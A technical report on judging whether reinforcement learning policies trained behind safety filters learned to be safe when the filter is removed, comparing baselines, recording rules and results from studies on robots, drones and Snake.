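# Choosing baselines for judging whether a reinforcement learning policy trained behind a safety filter learned to be safe

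## What a filter-off test measures

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. Errors do little harm in a video game but can do a great deal on a robot, so engineers often place a safety filter between the learning program and the machine it controls. The filter checks each action the program proposes and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. Researchers also call such mechanisms shields, safeguards or run time assurance. Some filters stay in place for the life of the system, while others are removed when training ends. The filter-off test examines whether the trained program is safe without its filter by switching the filter off and counting what goes wrong. The test is simple to run, but its result is easy to misread because people use it to support three different claims, each of which needs a different comparison.

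### Agents, policies and filters

When a cart carries linen through a hospital, the program that steers it is the agent, and the corridors, including their people, beds and one open stairwell, are its environment. Several times a second, the agent reads the state (the cart's position and speed, and whatever its sensors detect nearby) and selects an action, here a speed and a steering angle. It then receives a reward, a number set by a rule the designers wrote, such as +1 for reaching the ward and a small deduction for every second on the way. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one trip from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. If the designers left the stairwell out of the reward, training discourages driving into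 it only because a cart that falls down the stairs never reaches the ward.

An on-policy training algorithm needs actions that the agent's current policy selected, whereas an off-policy algorithm can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as on-policy and soft actor-critic (SAC) as off-policy. Both are common in experiments with filters. The distinction matters because a filter makes the machine carry out actions that the policy did not select.

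*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines a filter broadly as an automatic mechanism that monitors the system's state and modifies intended actions when it detects a risk. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort filters by what they do to the action. They start with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the filter can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cart is 0.6 metres short of a line painted at the top of the stairs, and the agent asks for 1 metre per second straight ahead.

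A replacement filter replaces the policy's requested action with a verified one that need not resemble it. The substitute may come from a failsafe controller, which would just brake, or be drawn at random from the verified actions.

A projection filter replaces the requested action a with the closest verified action, which is the a′ that minimizes the distance to a subject to φ(s, a′) = 1. Many projection filters take their safety condition from a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the border of the safe region. The filter then requires that h never shrink faster than αh, for some constant α. If h is the distance to the line and α = 0.5 per second, the cart, 0.6 metres from the line, may approach at no more than 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 metres per second, so the filter cuts the request from 1 to 0.3. The limit tightens as the cart gets closer to the line.

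Masking works before the agent chooses. If the cart can go fast ahead, slow ahead, left or right, or stop, the mask removes "fast ahead" and rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions to add up to one. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a yes-or-no flag for each action at every training step. A masked agent therefore never proposes an unsafe action. With replacement and projection, the executed action can differ from the proposed one, and studies vary in which of the two the learner stores.

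One reason to remove the filter is computing time. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a joint filter for twenty robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while the policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. Another reason is noisy sensing, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) raise for humanoid robots in *CBF-RL*, since a filter working from a wrong position estimate makes the wrong corrections. Filters also tend to be over-cautious because they can verify only a subset of the safe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues point out.

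Some policies are meant to run with the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each policy with the same filter in training and in deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. A filter-off test measures such a system in a configuration that nobody intends to use, though the result may still be useful if the filter could fail.

### Running the test

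In a filter-off test, the evaluator stops training, freezes the policy's parameters and removes the filter, so that every action the policy selects reaches the machine. The evaluator then runs many episodes from varied starting points and records the number of violations (the cart crosses the line), the number of successes (it reaches the ward) and the return.

The policy must be frozen for the test to measure only past training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) disabled a shield partway through training and let the agent go on learning, either by switching the shield off at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it. This is a sensible way to wean an agent off a shield, but later scores mix what the agent learned behind the shield with what it learned afterwards.

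Removing the filter also changes the problem that the policy faces. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains that in one common arrangement, the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, so it may learn an unsafe policy for a safeguarded environment. Throughout training, the filter brought the linen cart to a gentle stop when the policy chose full speed at the stairs, but in the filter-off test the same action makes the cart fall.

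The number of test episodes varies widely between studies. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran each finished policy 100 times, with and without the filter, and repeated the training from ten random seeds. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose agents play the video game Snake, used 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without. Gadipudi and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each of three seeds. Small samples leave wide margins of error. If 5 episodes in 100 contain a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, and even zero violations in 100 episodes is compatible with a rate of about 3%. These margins apply only to the frozen policy that was tested. Running more episodes with it will not show how much policies vary between training runs,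 and a second run with a different seed may produce one that behaves quite differently.

The number of violations also depends on whether an episode ends at the first one. In the pendulum task that Hamilton and colleagues used, an episode ends as soon as the pendulum tips past its limit, so it can contain at most one violation, whereas a cart that keeps rolling after crossing its line could record dozens. In their spacecraft-docking task, the test return includes safety deductions even for agents whose training reward left them out, so a low return can partly reflect deductions that the agent never encountered in training. Successes need to be reported separately because a policy can avoid violations by doing nothing, as a cart that never leaves the laundry room would.

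V(t, d) is the number of violations per episode for an agent trained under condition t and tested with the filter set to d, and S(t, d) is the agent's success rate. The training condition t is none, filter, penalty or filter+penalty, and d is on or off, which gives eight combinations.

| Training condition | Tested with filter on | Tested with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| None | V(none, on): an ordinary agent meets a filter for the first time | V(none, off): the ordinary agent alone |
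| Filter | V(filter, on): policy and filter together, as in training | V(filter, off): the filter-trained agent alone |
| Penalty | V(penalty, on): a penalty-trained agent meets a filter for the first time | V(penalty, off): the penalty-trained agent alone |
| Filter+penalty | V(filter+penalty, on): policy and filter together, as in training | V(filter+penalty, off): the agent alone, after training with both |

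"Penalty" has two meanings here. An agent that trains without a filter can lose reward for breaking the safety rule, which is a violation penalty. A working filter prevents violations, so designers instead deduct reward for each correction the filter makes. Hamilton and colleagues tested agents from all four rows in both columns. Yang and colleagues filled six of the eight cells, because they never tested agents trained without a filter with the filter on.

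### One score, three claims

Suppose the linen cart, after training behind its filter, commits 5 violations in 100 filter-off episodes, so that V(filter, off) = 0.05.

People may conclude that the policy is safe enough to run alone. Judging that requires a limit from outside the experiment. If a violation means brushing a wall, and the hospital will tolerate 10 brushes per 100 trips, the cart passes, at least on the point estimate. If a violation means a fall down the stairs, a cart that makes 40 trips a day will fall about twice a day. Comparing the cart with other trained agents doesn't help here, because it could be the safest agent in the study and still be unfit for the corridor. The test trips do have to resemble the real ones, since a score from empty corridors is weak evidence of how safe the cart will be during visiting hours.

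A different conclusion is that training behind the filter made the policy safer than it would otherwise have been. This is a causal claim, so the hospital's limit has no bearing on it. The natural comparison is the unfiltered baseline, which uses the same algorithm, task and reward but is trained with no filter and no added safety penalty. If V(none, off) = 0.40, the filter-trained cart commits an eighth as many violations as the baseline. If V(none, off) = 0.05, the filter prevented violations during training but had no visible effect on the policy's own safety. If V(none, off) = 0.01, the filter-trained cart commits five times as many violations as the baseline. But without a filter, the designers might well have used a penalty, which takes only a few lines of reward code. If V(none, off) = 0.40 and V(penalty, off) = 0.01, filter training produces a safer policy than training with no safety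 measure, but a less safe one than training with a penalty.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the agent learned the constraint itself. Yang and colleagues say that policies "internalize" safety when, after training with a filter and a safety reward, they act safely without the filter. To make the term testable, this report uses a stricter definition: a policy has internalized safety if it chooses safe actions itself where the filter would have intervened, and does so because of what it learned while training with the filter. A policy can fail to meet either condition and still score 0.05.

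A cart can avoid the stairs by braking at the line or by taking a back corridor that has no stairs. A tester can tell these apart by leaving the filter running in the background during the filter-off test, so that it records where it would have intervened but doesn't change what the cart does. Suppose two carts each have 5 violations over 100 episodes. One approached the stairs 200 times and stopped or turned in 195 of them. The other approached the stairs 5 times, crossed the line every time, and took the back corridor in the other 95 episodes. If a bed then blocks the back corridor, the cart that brakes should still cross the line on about one approach in forty. The other cart may now cross it on nearly every trip, because it learned only a route. Training behind a filter makes it likely that a learned route will be mistaken for learned braking. Gadipudi and colleagues note that a filter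 which prevents collisions also keeps near-collision states out of the training data, and those are the states in which one would want to know what the policy does.

The other half of the definition is about cause. Suppose the unfiltered baseline also approaches the stairs 200 times and stops or turns in 195 of them. Then the ordinary task reward, plus some early falls, was enough for the policy to learn braking, and there is no particular reason to credit the filter. So a claim of internalization needs evidence about behavior near the constraint and a comparison with training without the filter, and the 0.05 alone provides neither.

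Dependence is the failure that filter-off tests most often look for. An agent depends on its filter if it behaves safely, or succeeds, only while the filter is on. Hamilton and colleagues detect this by testing the same policy with and without the filter and looking for a significant drop in return and success. The drop can show up in success alone. Suppose the cart still commits 5 violations per 100 episodes without its filter, but reaches the ward in only 40% of trips, down from 95% with it. The cart is dependent, even though its violation count makes it look nearly harmless. Perhaps it relied on the filter's corrections to steer it past obstacles, and without them it stands in front of a parked bed until time runs out.

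Showing that a policy does not depend on its filter does not establish that it has internalized the safe behavior. The cart that takes the back corridor scores almost the same with the filter on or off, because it rarely goes where the filter would act. It shows almost no dependence on the filter, even though it has not learned to stop at the stairs.

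## How training behind a filter changes what an agent learns

A filter can make the machine execute a different action from the one the policy selects. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) distinguishes the virtual policy π, which the learning algorithm adjusts, from the empirical policy π̇, which describes what the machine does. The empirical policy is defined as π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the machine executes action a in state s after the filter has acted on the choices of π. All the training data come from the empirical policy, but a test with the filter off runs the virtual policy.

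A filter can influence the virtual policy in five ways. It changes which states the agent visits, how long episodes last, which consequences follow a request, and which action and reward the learner stores. Designers may also deduct reward when the filter intervenes. Any of these can lower V(filter, off), but the agent learns the constraint only if they give it reason to rank the safe action above the unsafe one in states where the filter would act. An effect that only takes the agent to different states, or gives it more practice in some of them, is a change in exploration.

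### States, episode length and consequences

Early in training, an unfiltered linen cart explores the whole corridor and sometimes ends up on the stairs. A filtered cart never crosses the line, so it collects no data beyond it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the type of filter also affects which actions the agent practises within the safe region. Projection moves every unsafe request to the edge of the verified set, so the executed actions concentrate there. If the limit is 0.3 metres per second, requests for 0.4, 0.7 and 1 all become 0.3, and the cart gets far more practice at 0.3 than at 0.1. A failsafe controller adds extra braking. Random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the safe actions, while masking restricts exploration to those actions without otherwise changing the exploration strategy. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, projection also tended to leave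 few verified actions at the next step, so a few unsafe requests in a row could leave the agent almost no choice.

This narrowing can help with the task. The filtered agents in that study earned more reward at the start of training than the unfiltered ones and converged at least as fast, which the paper attributes partly to having fewer actions to explore. It adds that unfiltered agents may sometimes learn more about how the system behaves, because they tried the unsafe actions. These are all effects of changed exploration, which can produce a safer policy, for instance one that has settled on the back corridor, without teaching the agent to stop at the stairs.

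In tasks that end at the first violation, a filter also changes exploration by letting episodes run longer. Suppose a full trip takes 400 steps and early unfiltered policies usually fall at about step 100. In 40,000 training steps, the unfiltered cart makes about 400 short trips, nearly all in the first quarter of the route. The filtered cart makes 100 full-length trips and gets much more practice near the ward. That practice should raise its success rate, but it has nothing to do with the stairs.

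Ending episodes early also affects incentives. If the cart loses 0.001 of reward per step, a trip that runs out of time after 400 steps scores −0.4, while a fall at step 100 scores −0.1. An unfiltered agent that cannot yet find the ward therefore scores higher by falling. The filter prevents falls during training, but the agent can fall when it is tested without the filter.

The filter changes the consequences of the policy's actions, which makes the constraint harder to learn. An unfiltered cart can learn to brake from its falls, but a filtered cart's data contain no falls. The data do include the filter's braking and its results. Whether the policy learns from them depends on whether training attributes those results to the action the policy proposed or to the one the filter substituted.

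### What the learner records

After each step, the learner stores a tuple of the state, an action, the next state s′ and a reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four rules for recording this tuple when the filter changes the requested action a into the executed action aᵠ.

| Rule | What the learner stores after a correction |
|---|---|
| Naive | (s, a, s′, r(s, aᵠ)) |
| Adaption penalty | (s, a, s′, r(s, aᵠ) + r_penalty(s, a, aᵠ)) |
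| Safe action | (s, aᵠ, s′, r(s, aᵠ)) |
| Both | The adaption-penalty tuple and the safe-action tuple |

The next state and the task reward are always those that followed from aᵠ. The naive rule pairs them with the action that the policy requested. This suits on-policy algorithms, but it attaches the results of a safe action to an unsafe one. The safe-action rule records what happened accurately but trains on an action that the policy did not choose, so it fits off-policy algorithms better. The adaption penalty adds a negative term, r_penalty, to the reward in the naive tuple. The penalty can be constant or grow with the distance between a and aᵠ. Designers can also apply it without letting the filter act, which makes it a separate baseline.

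The same study, whose journal version appeared in 2023, compared the rules on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. It averaged results over five algorithm variants, including SAC and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds each. The adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate with both replacement and projection filters, and its reward exceeded the average of the unfiltered agents. The safe-action and "both" rules helped when the filter used projection but hurt when it used replacement. The paper's likely explanation is that replacement changes actions more, so the stored action is one the policy would rarely have chosen. The harm was most visible with PPO, as expected for an on-policy algorithm.

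A low intervention rate is some evidence of learning, since it means the policy's own requests were mostly safe, but it covers only the states the filtered agent visited. The penalty in these experiments was a simple constant. According to the paper, other tasks may need careful tuning, or the rule may not work for them at all. Results from 2026, described below, support this.

### One state beside a cliff

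A one-decision example shows how each rule affects a filter-off test. An agent beside a cliff can take a safe action, which leads to a return of 8, or an unsafe one, which leads to −100 without a filter. During training, a filter replaces the unsafe action with the safe one. The agent tries both actions many times and keeps a table with one estimated value for each. In the test, it picks the action with the higher value.

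| Training condition | Value of safe action | Value of unsafe action | Choice with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 | −100 | Safe |
| Filter, naive rule | 8 | 8 | Coin toss |
| Filter, safe-action rule, values start at 0 | 8 | 0 | Safe |
| Filter, safe-action rule, values start at 10 | 8 | 10 | Unsafe |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 8 | 7 | Safe |

Under the naive rule, every unsafe request leads to the safe action's outcome, so both values settle at 8. The agent correctly learns that its choice makes no difference with the filter on. With the filter off, it falls half the time, so its average return is (8 − 100) / 2 = −46. If every episode passes the cliff once, V(filter, off) = 0.5.

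Under the safe-action rule, the learner never stores the unsafe action, so that action keeps its initial value. If the table started at 0, the agent picks the safe action. If it started at 10, a common way to encourage exploration, the agent keeps requesting the unsafe action throughout training, because each correction updates the estimate for the safe action and leaves the 10 unchanged. Two agents with identical filters, rewards and executed actions can therefore get opposite results in a filter-off test. The agent that started at 0 behaves safely where the filter would have intervened, and it learned the safe action's value of 8 behind the filter, so it arguably meets the definition of internalization. But its preference for the safe action depends on the unsafe action's initial value, which a programmer set before training.

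A neural network has no separate entry for each action, so it extrapolates an untried action's value from the actions in its training data instead of keeping an initial value. Suppose the cart's stored speeds near the stairs never exceed 0.3 metres per second, and the return rises with speed up to that point. A network fitted to those data could easily predict an even higher return at 1 metre per second.

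The correction penalty is the only filtered condition in the table whose training signal differs between the unsafe action and the safe one, so an agent trained with it counts as having learned the constraint. (The "both" rule would give the same 8 and 7.) Any penalty above zero is enough here, because the two outcomes are otherwise equal. A larger penalty is needed if the filter's substitute is better than anything the agent can do by itself. Suppose the filter responds to an unsafe request with a skilled manoeuvre that returns 9.5. With a penalty of 1, the unsafe request is worth 8.5, which still beats 8, so the agent learns to trigger the filter and will go over the cliff when the filter is off. The penalty would have to exceed 1.5 to prevent this.

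### Action aliasing

With continuous actions, the naive tie at the cliff extends over a range of requests. A projection filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe action, so they all lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. For the cart near the stairs, the filter changes every request above 0.3 metres per second to 0.3.

The problem comes from how the algorithm updates the policy. Many algorithms for continuous actions train a second network, the critic, whose output q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. They then shift the policy's action in the direction that increases q. The slope of q with respect to the action depends on where the designers put the filter.

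If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates requested actions. For a policy that always returns the same action in a given state, the update to its parameters θ is proportional to

∂q/∂a × ∂a/∂θ.

A perfect critic would give requests of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 the same value as 0.3, so ∂q/∂a is zero everywhere above the limit of 0.3. A policy that requests 1 therefore gets no gradient to move it back toward 0.3. The paper calls this a flat-lining critic. If actions have several dimensions, the gradient is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the cart could still learn to steer.

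If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the filter:

∂q/∂aᵠ × ∂aᵠ/∂a × ∂a/∂θ.

Now the middle factor is zero, because lowering the request from 1 to 0.9 leaves the executed speed at 0.3. This zero is always there because it follows from the filter's equations. By contrast, the critic's output is flat only if the critic is accurate, and a real critic's errors can leave enough slope to learn from.

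In a demonstration, Markgraf and colleagues fixed the drone in one state and applied 50 updates to its action. Without a filter, the action moved to the best safe choice. With the filter in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action whose projection was not the best safe choice either. With the filter in the policy, it also stopped short of the best choice. They also prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or the policy. That return assumes the filter stays on, so a policy can achieve it and still request unsafe actions.

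The full experiments used four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing the drone, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. With TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy returns one action per state, putting the filter in the environment usually worked better than putting it in the policy. On the drone task, the average return was −49.4 with the filter in the environment and −66.3 with it in the policy, where several runs failed to converge. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm that samples actions at random and whose critic estimates the value of states only, the two arrangements give identical updates, which the paper also proves.

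The remedies all penalise the distance between the requested and the executed action, so that the reward again varies with the request. When the filter is in the environment, the learner deducts w‖a − aᵠ‖² from the reward, where a is the requested action, aᵠ is the executed action and w sets the size of the penalty. With w = 1, a request for 1 metre per second reduces the cart's reward by 0.49, and a request for 0.4 reduces it by 0.01, so the policy now earns more by requesting the lower speed. The table gives the results for TD3, averaged over seven training runs with ten test seeds each.

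| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, w = 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0.0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Drone | 194.2 | 45.9 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Obstacle course | 83.9 | 97.5 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Building energy | 17.2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

The correction penalty worked as intended on the drone. On the pendulum task, the policy rarely triggered the filter even without the penalty, so the penalty had little to correct and only hurt performance. On the obstacle course, the penalty made interventions more frequent. The shortest path there runs close to the obstacles, and the paper attributes the poor results to the difficulty of balancing the task against safety. A smaller penalty, w = 0.5, did slightly better than none. With A2C, however, every penalty size increased interventions on this course, from 56.9 without a penalty to 100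 at w = 1. Adding a correction penalty to teach the constraint therefore does not show that the agent learned it.

When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot help, because the zero gradient comes from the filter's derivative. One remedy adds the squared distance between the requested and filtered actions directly to the policy's training loss. This accounts only for the current step and pulls requests only as far as the boundary of the safe set. The paper proposes a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates the sum of future penalties for each requested action and can draw requests into the interior. On the drone task with w = 2, the added loss improved the return from −66.3 to −49.3, but interventions fell only from 199.7 to 192.5. The penalty critic reached a return of −44.3 with 134.9 interventions. On the obstacle course, where the best safe actions lie on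 the boundary, the added loss did better than the penalty critic. With either remedy, differentiating through the filter made training 3 to 12 times slower.

These tests kept the filter on. It corrected every unsafe request before the request could lead to anything worse, so the intervention counts cannot be used to calculate how many violations would occur with the filter off. A policy that has learned to aim exactly at the boundary of what the filter allows might trigger few interventions and still have almost no margin for error without the filter.

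### Treating an intervention as a failure

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a filter for policies that will eventually run without it. Their filter has a backup policy μ, such as braking, and an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. It intervenes when

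Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

that is, when the requested action is riskier than the backup by more than a tolerance η.

When the filter intervenes, the backup policy takes control of the machine, but the learner's episode is recorded as ending with the action it requested and a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and unsafe states give 0, so requesting a blocked action scores lower than an actual violation would. Beside the cliff, the unsafe action would be worth −1 and the safe one 8. The learner also gets no credit for anything the backup policy achieves afterwards, so it can no longer exploit the skilled manoeuvre worth 9.5.

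This design supports a guarantee about the policy with the filter off. Let U be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, with early steps weighted more heavily than late ones by the discount factor γ. With η = 0 and an accurate estimate of the backup policy's risk, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

U(π̂) ≤ U(μ) + ε,

where ε is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible in the recorded version of the task. The argument has two steps. Runs with and without the filter are identical until the first intervention, so removing the filter adds no more risk than the probability of triggering it. And each trigger costs at least 1 compared with choosing an allowed action, so a policy within ε of the best return can trigger the filter with a probability of at most ε.

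The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Unsafe states are permanent and pay no reward.
- The backup policy is safe from the starting states, though not necessarily from everywhere.
- The risk estimate is cautious enough. An error of σ per step, together with the tolerance η, can add up to (σ + η)/(1 − γ) to the bound. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 could add 0.1.
- Wherever the filter blocks one action, it allows at least one other. The paper calls such a set of blocked actions "partial", and the intervention rule above ensures this whenever η is not negative.
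- The learner finds a nearly optimal policy.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, so a policy 1% short of the maximum may have ε = 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Calculating ε for a neural network also requires knowing the best possible return. Finally, the guarantee does not determine how the policy stays safe. A cart can avoid triggering the filter by braking at the stairs or by taking the back corridor.

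Wagener and colleagues also bound how much return the agent can lose because the filter limits exploration. If a better policy would trigger the filter with probability P, the learned policy's return may be lower than that policy's by up to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε. For P = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 points out of a possible 100, plus ε.

In their experiments, a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One filter used a simple heuristic, the predicted height after the next action. It allowed no violations in training, but the policies trained behind it were consistently unsafe when they ran without it. Policies trained behind another filter, which planned several steps ahead, were consistently safe, although both filters gave the learner the same signal after an intervention. According to the paper, the likely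 reason for the difference is that the heuristic's blocked set was not partial, meaning that the filter let the robot reach states where it then blocked every action. In such a state, the learner has no allowed action to prefer, and the reward it collected on the way there can outweigh the final −1.

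## The same algorithm trained without a filter

Comparing two filters with each other, as in the half-cheetah experiment, cannot show whether either one made the policy safer than ordinary training would have. That requires the unfiltered baseline. The filter-trained policy and the baseline both run with the filter off, and the result is the difference

Δ = V(filter, off) − V(none, off),

averaged over several training runs of each kind. A negative Δ means that training behind the filter left the policy safer.

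Δ is the total effect of everything the filter changed in training, and these changes can offset each other. Suppose longer episodes give the linen cart practice that prevents 10 falls per 100 trips, but never having seen a fall causes 10 others. Δ is then zero, although the filter changed the cart's behavior in two ways. The total is still the right quantity for an engineer deciding whether to train behind a filter, because that decision brings all of these changes at once.

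### Making the two training runs comparable

According to Hamilton and colleagues, the comparison is fair only if both agents face the same start states and the same rules for ending an episode. When they tried to replicate earlier studies from the original code, they found that some had changed the start states only for the safe method, some had made the ordinary agent learn to recover from crashes no real vehicle would survive, and some had tuned only the safe method. Once they accounted for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

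The two agents' start states can accidentally differ, because a filter is convenient for choosing them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a procedure that draws a start state at random, checks whether the filter can find a safe way forward from it, and draws again if not. This makes training more efficient. Suppose, though, that one random start in five has the cart rolling toward the stairs too fast to stop. An unfiltered cart that trains from all the starts falls in a fifth of its episodes whatever it does, and it learns nothing about braking from those falls. Both agents should therefore use the same procedure in training and the same start states in the test.

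Rules for ending an episode are harder to settle, since the same rule can make training harder for only one of the two agents. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal in a 1.5-metre arena with one obstacle. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for every step it spent in the obstacle, since a collision did not end the episode. At its fixed speed, the robot takes about 20 steps to drive through the middle, so it can lose 200 points in a single crossing. They justify this rule by arguing that real damage continues after a crash. Hamilton and colleagues would end the episode at any crash from which a real vehicle could not recover, because otherwise the agent must learn what to do after crashing as well as how to do the task. A filtered agent never has to learn what to do after crashing, so if episodes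 continue after a crash, part of Δ reflects the extra difficulty of the baseline's training.

### Rewards that already punish collisions

The task reward must also be the same for both agents, but Δ can depend heavily on what that reward includes. Suppose the cart earns 1 for reaching the ward and loses 0.001 per step. The route past the stairs takes 100 steps, and even a trained cart falls on one trip in ten, about halfway along. The back corridor takes 300 steps and has no stairs. The average return is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.805 for the route past the stairs and 0.7 for the back corridor, so the unfiltered cart learns to go past the stairs, and V(none, off) = 0.10.

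Suppose the task reward also included a penalty of 10 for each fall. The unfiltered cart's return by the stairs drops to −0.195, so it switches to the back corridor, and V(none, off) = 0. The filtered cart never falls in training and so never incurs the penalty. Under either reward, its return by the stairs is about 0.9, and it prefers that route. If it falls on one trip in ten once the filter is off, Δ is 0 with the first reward and +0.10 with the second, even though the filtered cart is the same in both cases.

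Training without the filter thus compares the filter with no safety signal if the reward leaves out collisions, and with a violation penalty built into the task if the reward includes them. Most published baselines include such a penalty, but its size varies. In the navigation task that Yang and colleagues used, hitting an obstacle subtracts 1 point, while a single full-speed step toward the goal adds 20. In the Snake experiment below, the penalty for losing a game is as large as the reward for winning one.

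### The Snake experiment

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* made this comparison in a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The learning agent played against an already trained agent.

A snake can choose its direction only at crossings, so the shield does its calculations while the snake travels down the corridor between them. It models the positions that both snakes could reach in the near future. For each exit from the next crossing, it calculates the probability of a collision if the agent takes that exit and then plays as safely as possible. It blocks every exit whose collision probability exceeds a threshold λ, such as 0.01 (a 1% risk), but always leaves the safest one open.

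A plain shield only blocks actions, while the paper's "informed" shield also gives the learner a reward of −100 for every blocked exit. This penalty applies whether or not the agent would have chosen the exit, whereas an ordinary correction penalty applies only to actions the agent requested. The informed shield was tested with λ = 0.01 and with a much more permissive λ = 0.5.

They trained deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, for 270,000 steps under each of four conditions: no shield, a plain shield, and the two informed shields. They used two reward schemes on two maps. Agent 2 earned 30 per apple and 100 for winning by apples, lost 100 for a defeat or a tie, and gained nothing for cutting off its opponent. Agent 3 earned only 10 per apple but 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie, so it had a reason to take risks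 near the other snake. Every 10,000 steps, they tested the current policy in 1,000 games without a shield. After training, they also tested Agent 3 in 1,000 games with a shield at λ = 0.01. Agent 3's final results were as follows.

| Training condition | Wins, filter off | Average reward, filter off | Wins, filter on | Average reward, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
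| Plain shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the filter off, the agent that trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one that trained behind the plain shield, and 94 more than the better of the two informed agents. With the filter on, all four won nearly the same number. Wins are an indirect measure of safety, because an agent also loses if its opponent finishes its apples first. But the paper's collision counts for filter-off games also favour the agent that trained without a shield. Agent 2 did not learn the constraint behind the plain shield or the permissive informed shield. Training behind the strict informed shield reduced its collisions considerably, but not as much as training without a shield.

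The paper attributes the plain shield's result to the missing punishment. An unshielded snake loses 100 when it crashes, but a shielded one never crashes, so an unsafe exit can look like a good option. The cliff example has the same problem, except that there the untried action keeps its starting value, while here a network guesses the value.

The informed agents did receive a punishment, so their poor results need another explanation. The paper suggests that the −100 may come too early, at exits that could lead to a collision several moves later, which may make it harder for the agent to connect the punishment with the collision. The researchers did not test this. Missing data could also be responsible, since an informed agent gets a warning at the crossing but never experiences the last few moves before a crash. The penalty may also be too large. An exit with a 2% risk of a defeat worth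 −100 should carry a penalty of about 2 points, but the strict informed shield deducts 100, the same as for a certain crash.

Chance in the test games cannot explain the main result, a gap of 17.2 percentage points between no shield and the plain shield. With 1,000 games per agent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 14 to 21 points. The gap between the two informed agents is small enough to be due to chance. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because the paper mentions no repeated runs with different seeds and each row of the table seems to describe a single trained network. If win rates typically varied by 10 percentage points from one seed to another, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 14, and a gap of 17 would not be unusual. The results agree across two reward schemes and three kinds of shield, which makes a fluke less likely,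 but all three comparisons within a scheme share one unshielded network. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Filter-off comparisons since 2025

Yang and colleagues found a similar result with PPO and a projection filter. A simulated point robot had to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. In 1,000 random environments with the filter off, the policy trained with the filter but no added safety reward succeeded 38.7% of the time, and the unfiltered baseline succeeded 51.4% of the time. As in the Snake experiment, the result is weaker because the study reports one success rate for each method and no spread across training seeds.

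Guerrier and colleagues trained their robot with SAC from ten seeds. The filter-trained robot learned to reach the goal from any starting position, but drove through the obstacle when the filter was off. Its critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot was facing it. The unfiltered baseline also collided sometimes, and it never learned to reach the goal, even with a filter on during the test. Filter training produced a more capable robot, but neither robot learned to avoid the obstacle reliably.

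Without an unfiltered baseline, even an extreme score with the filter off is weak evidence about the effect of training behind the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated robots with SAC and a filter, in an arena with four obstacles. With the filter off, every robot reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes contained a collision. They attribute this to action aliasing, which is plausible, but they report no SAC policy trained without a filter on the same task. Such a policy might have collided in 98% of episodes or in 10%. The collision rate is a good reason not to run these robots without the filter, but it doesn't show that training with the filter made them unsafe.

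### Why training curves are misleading

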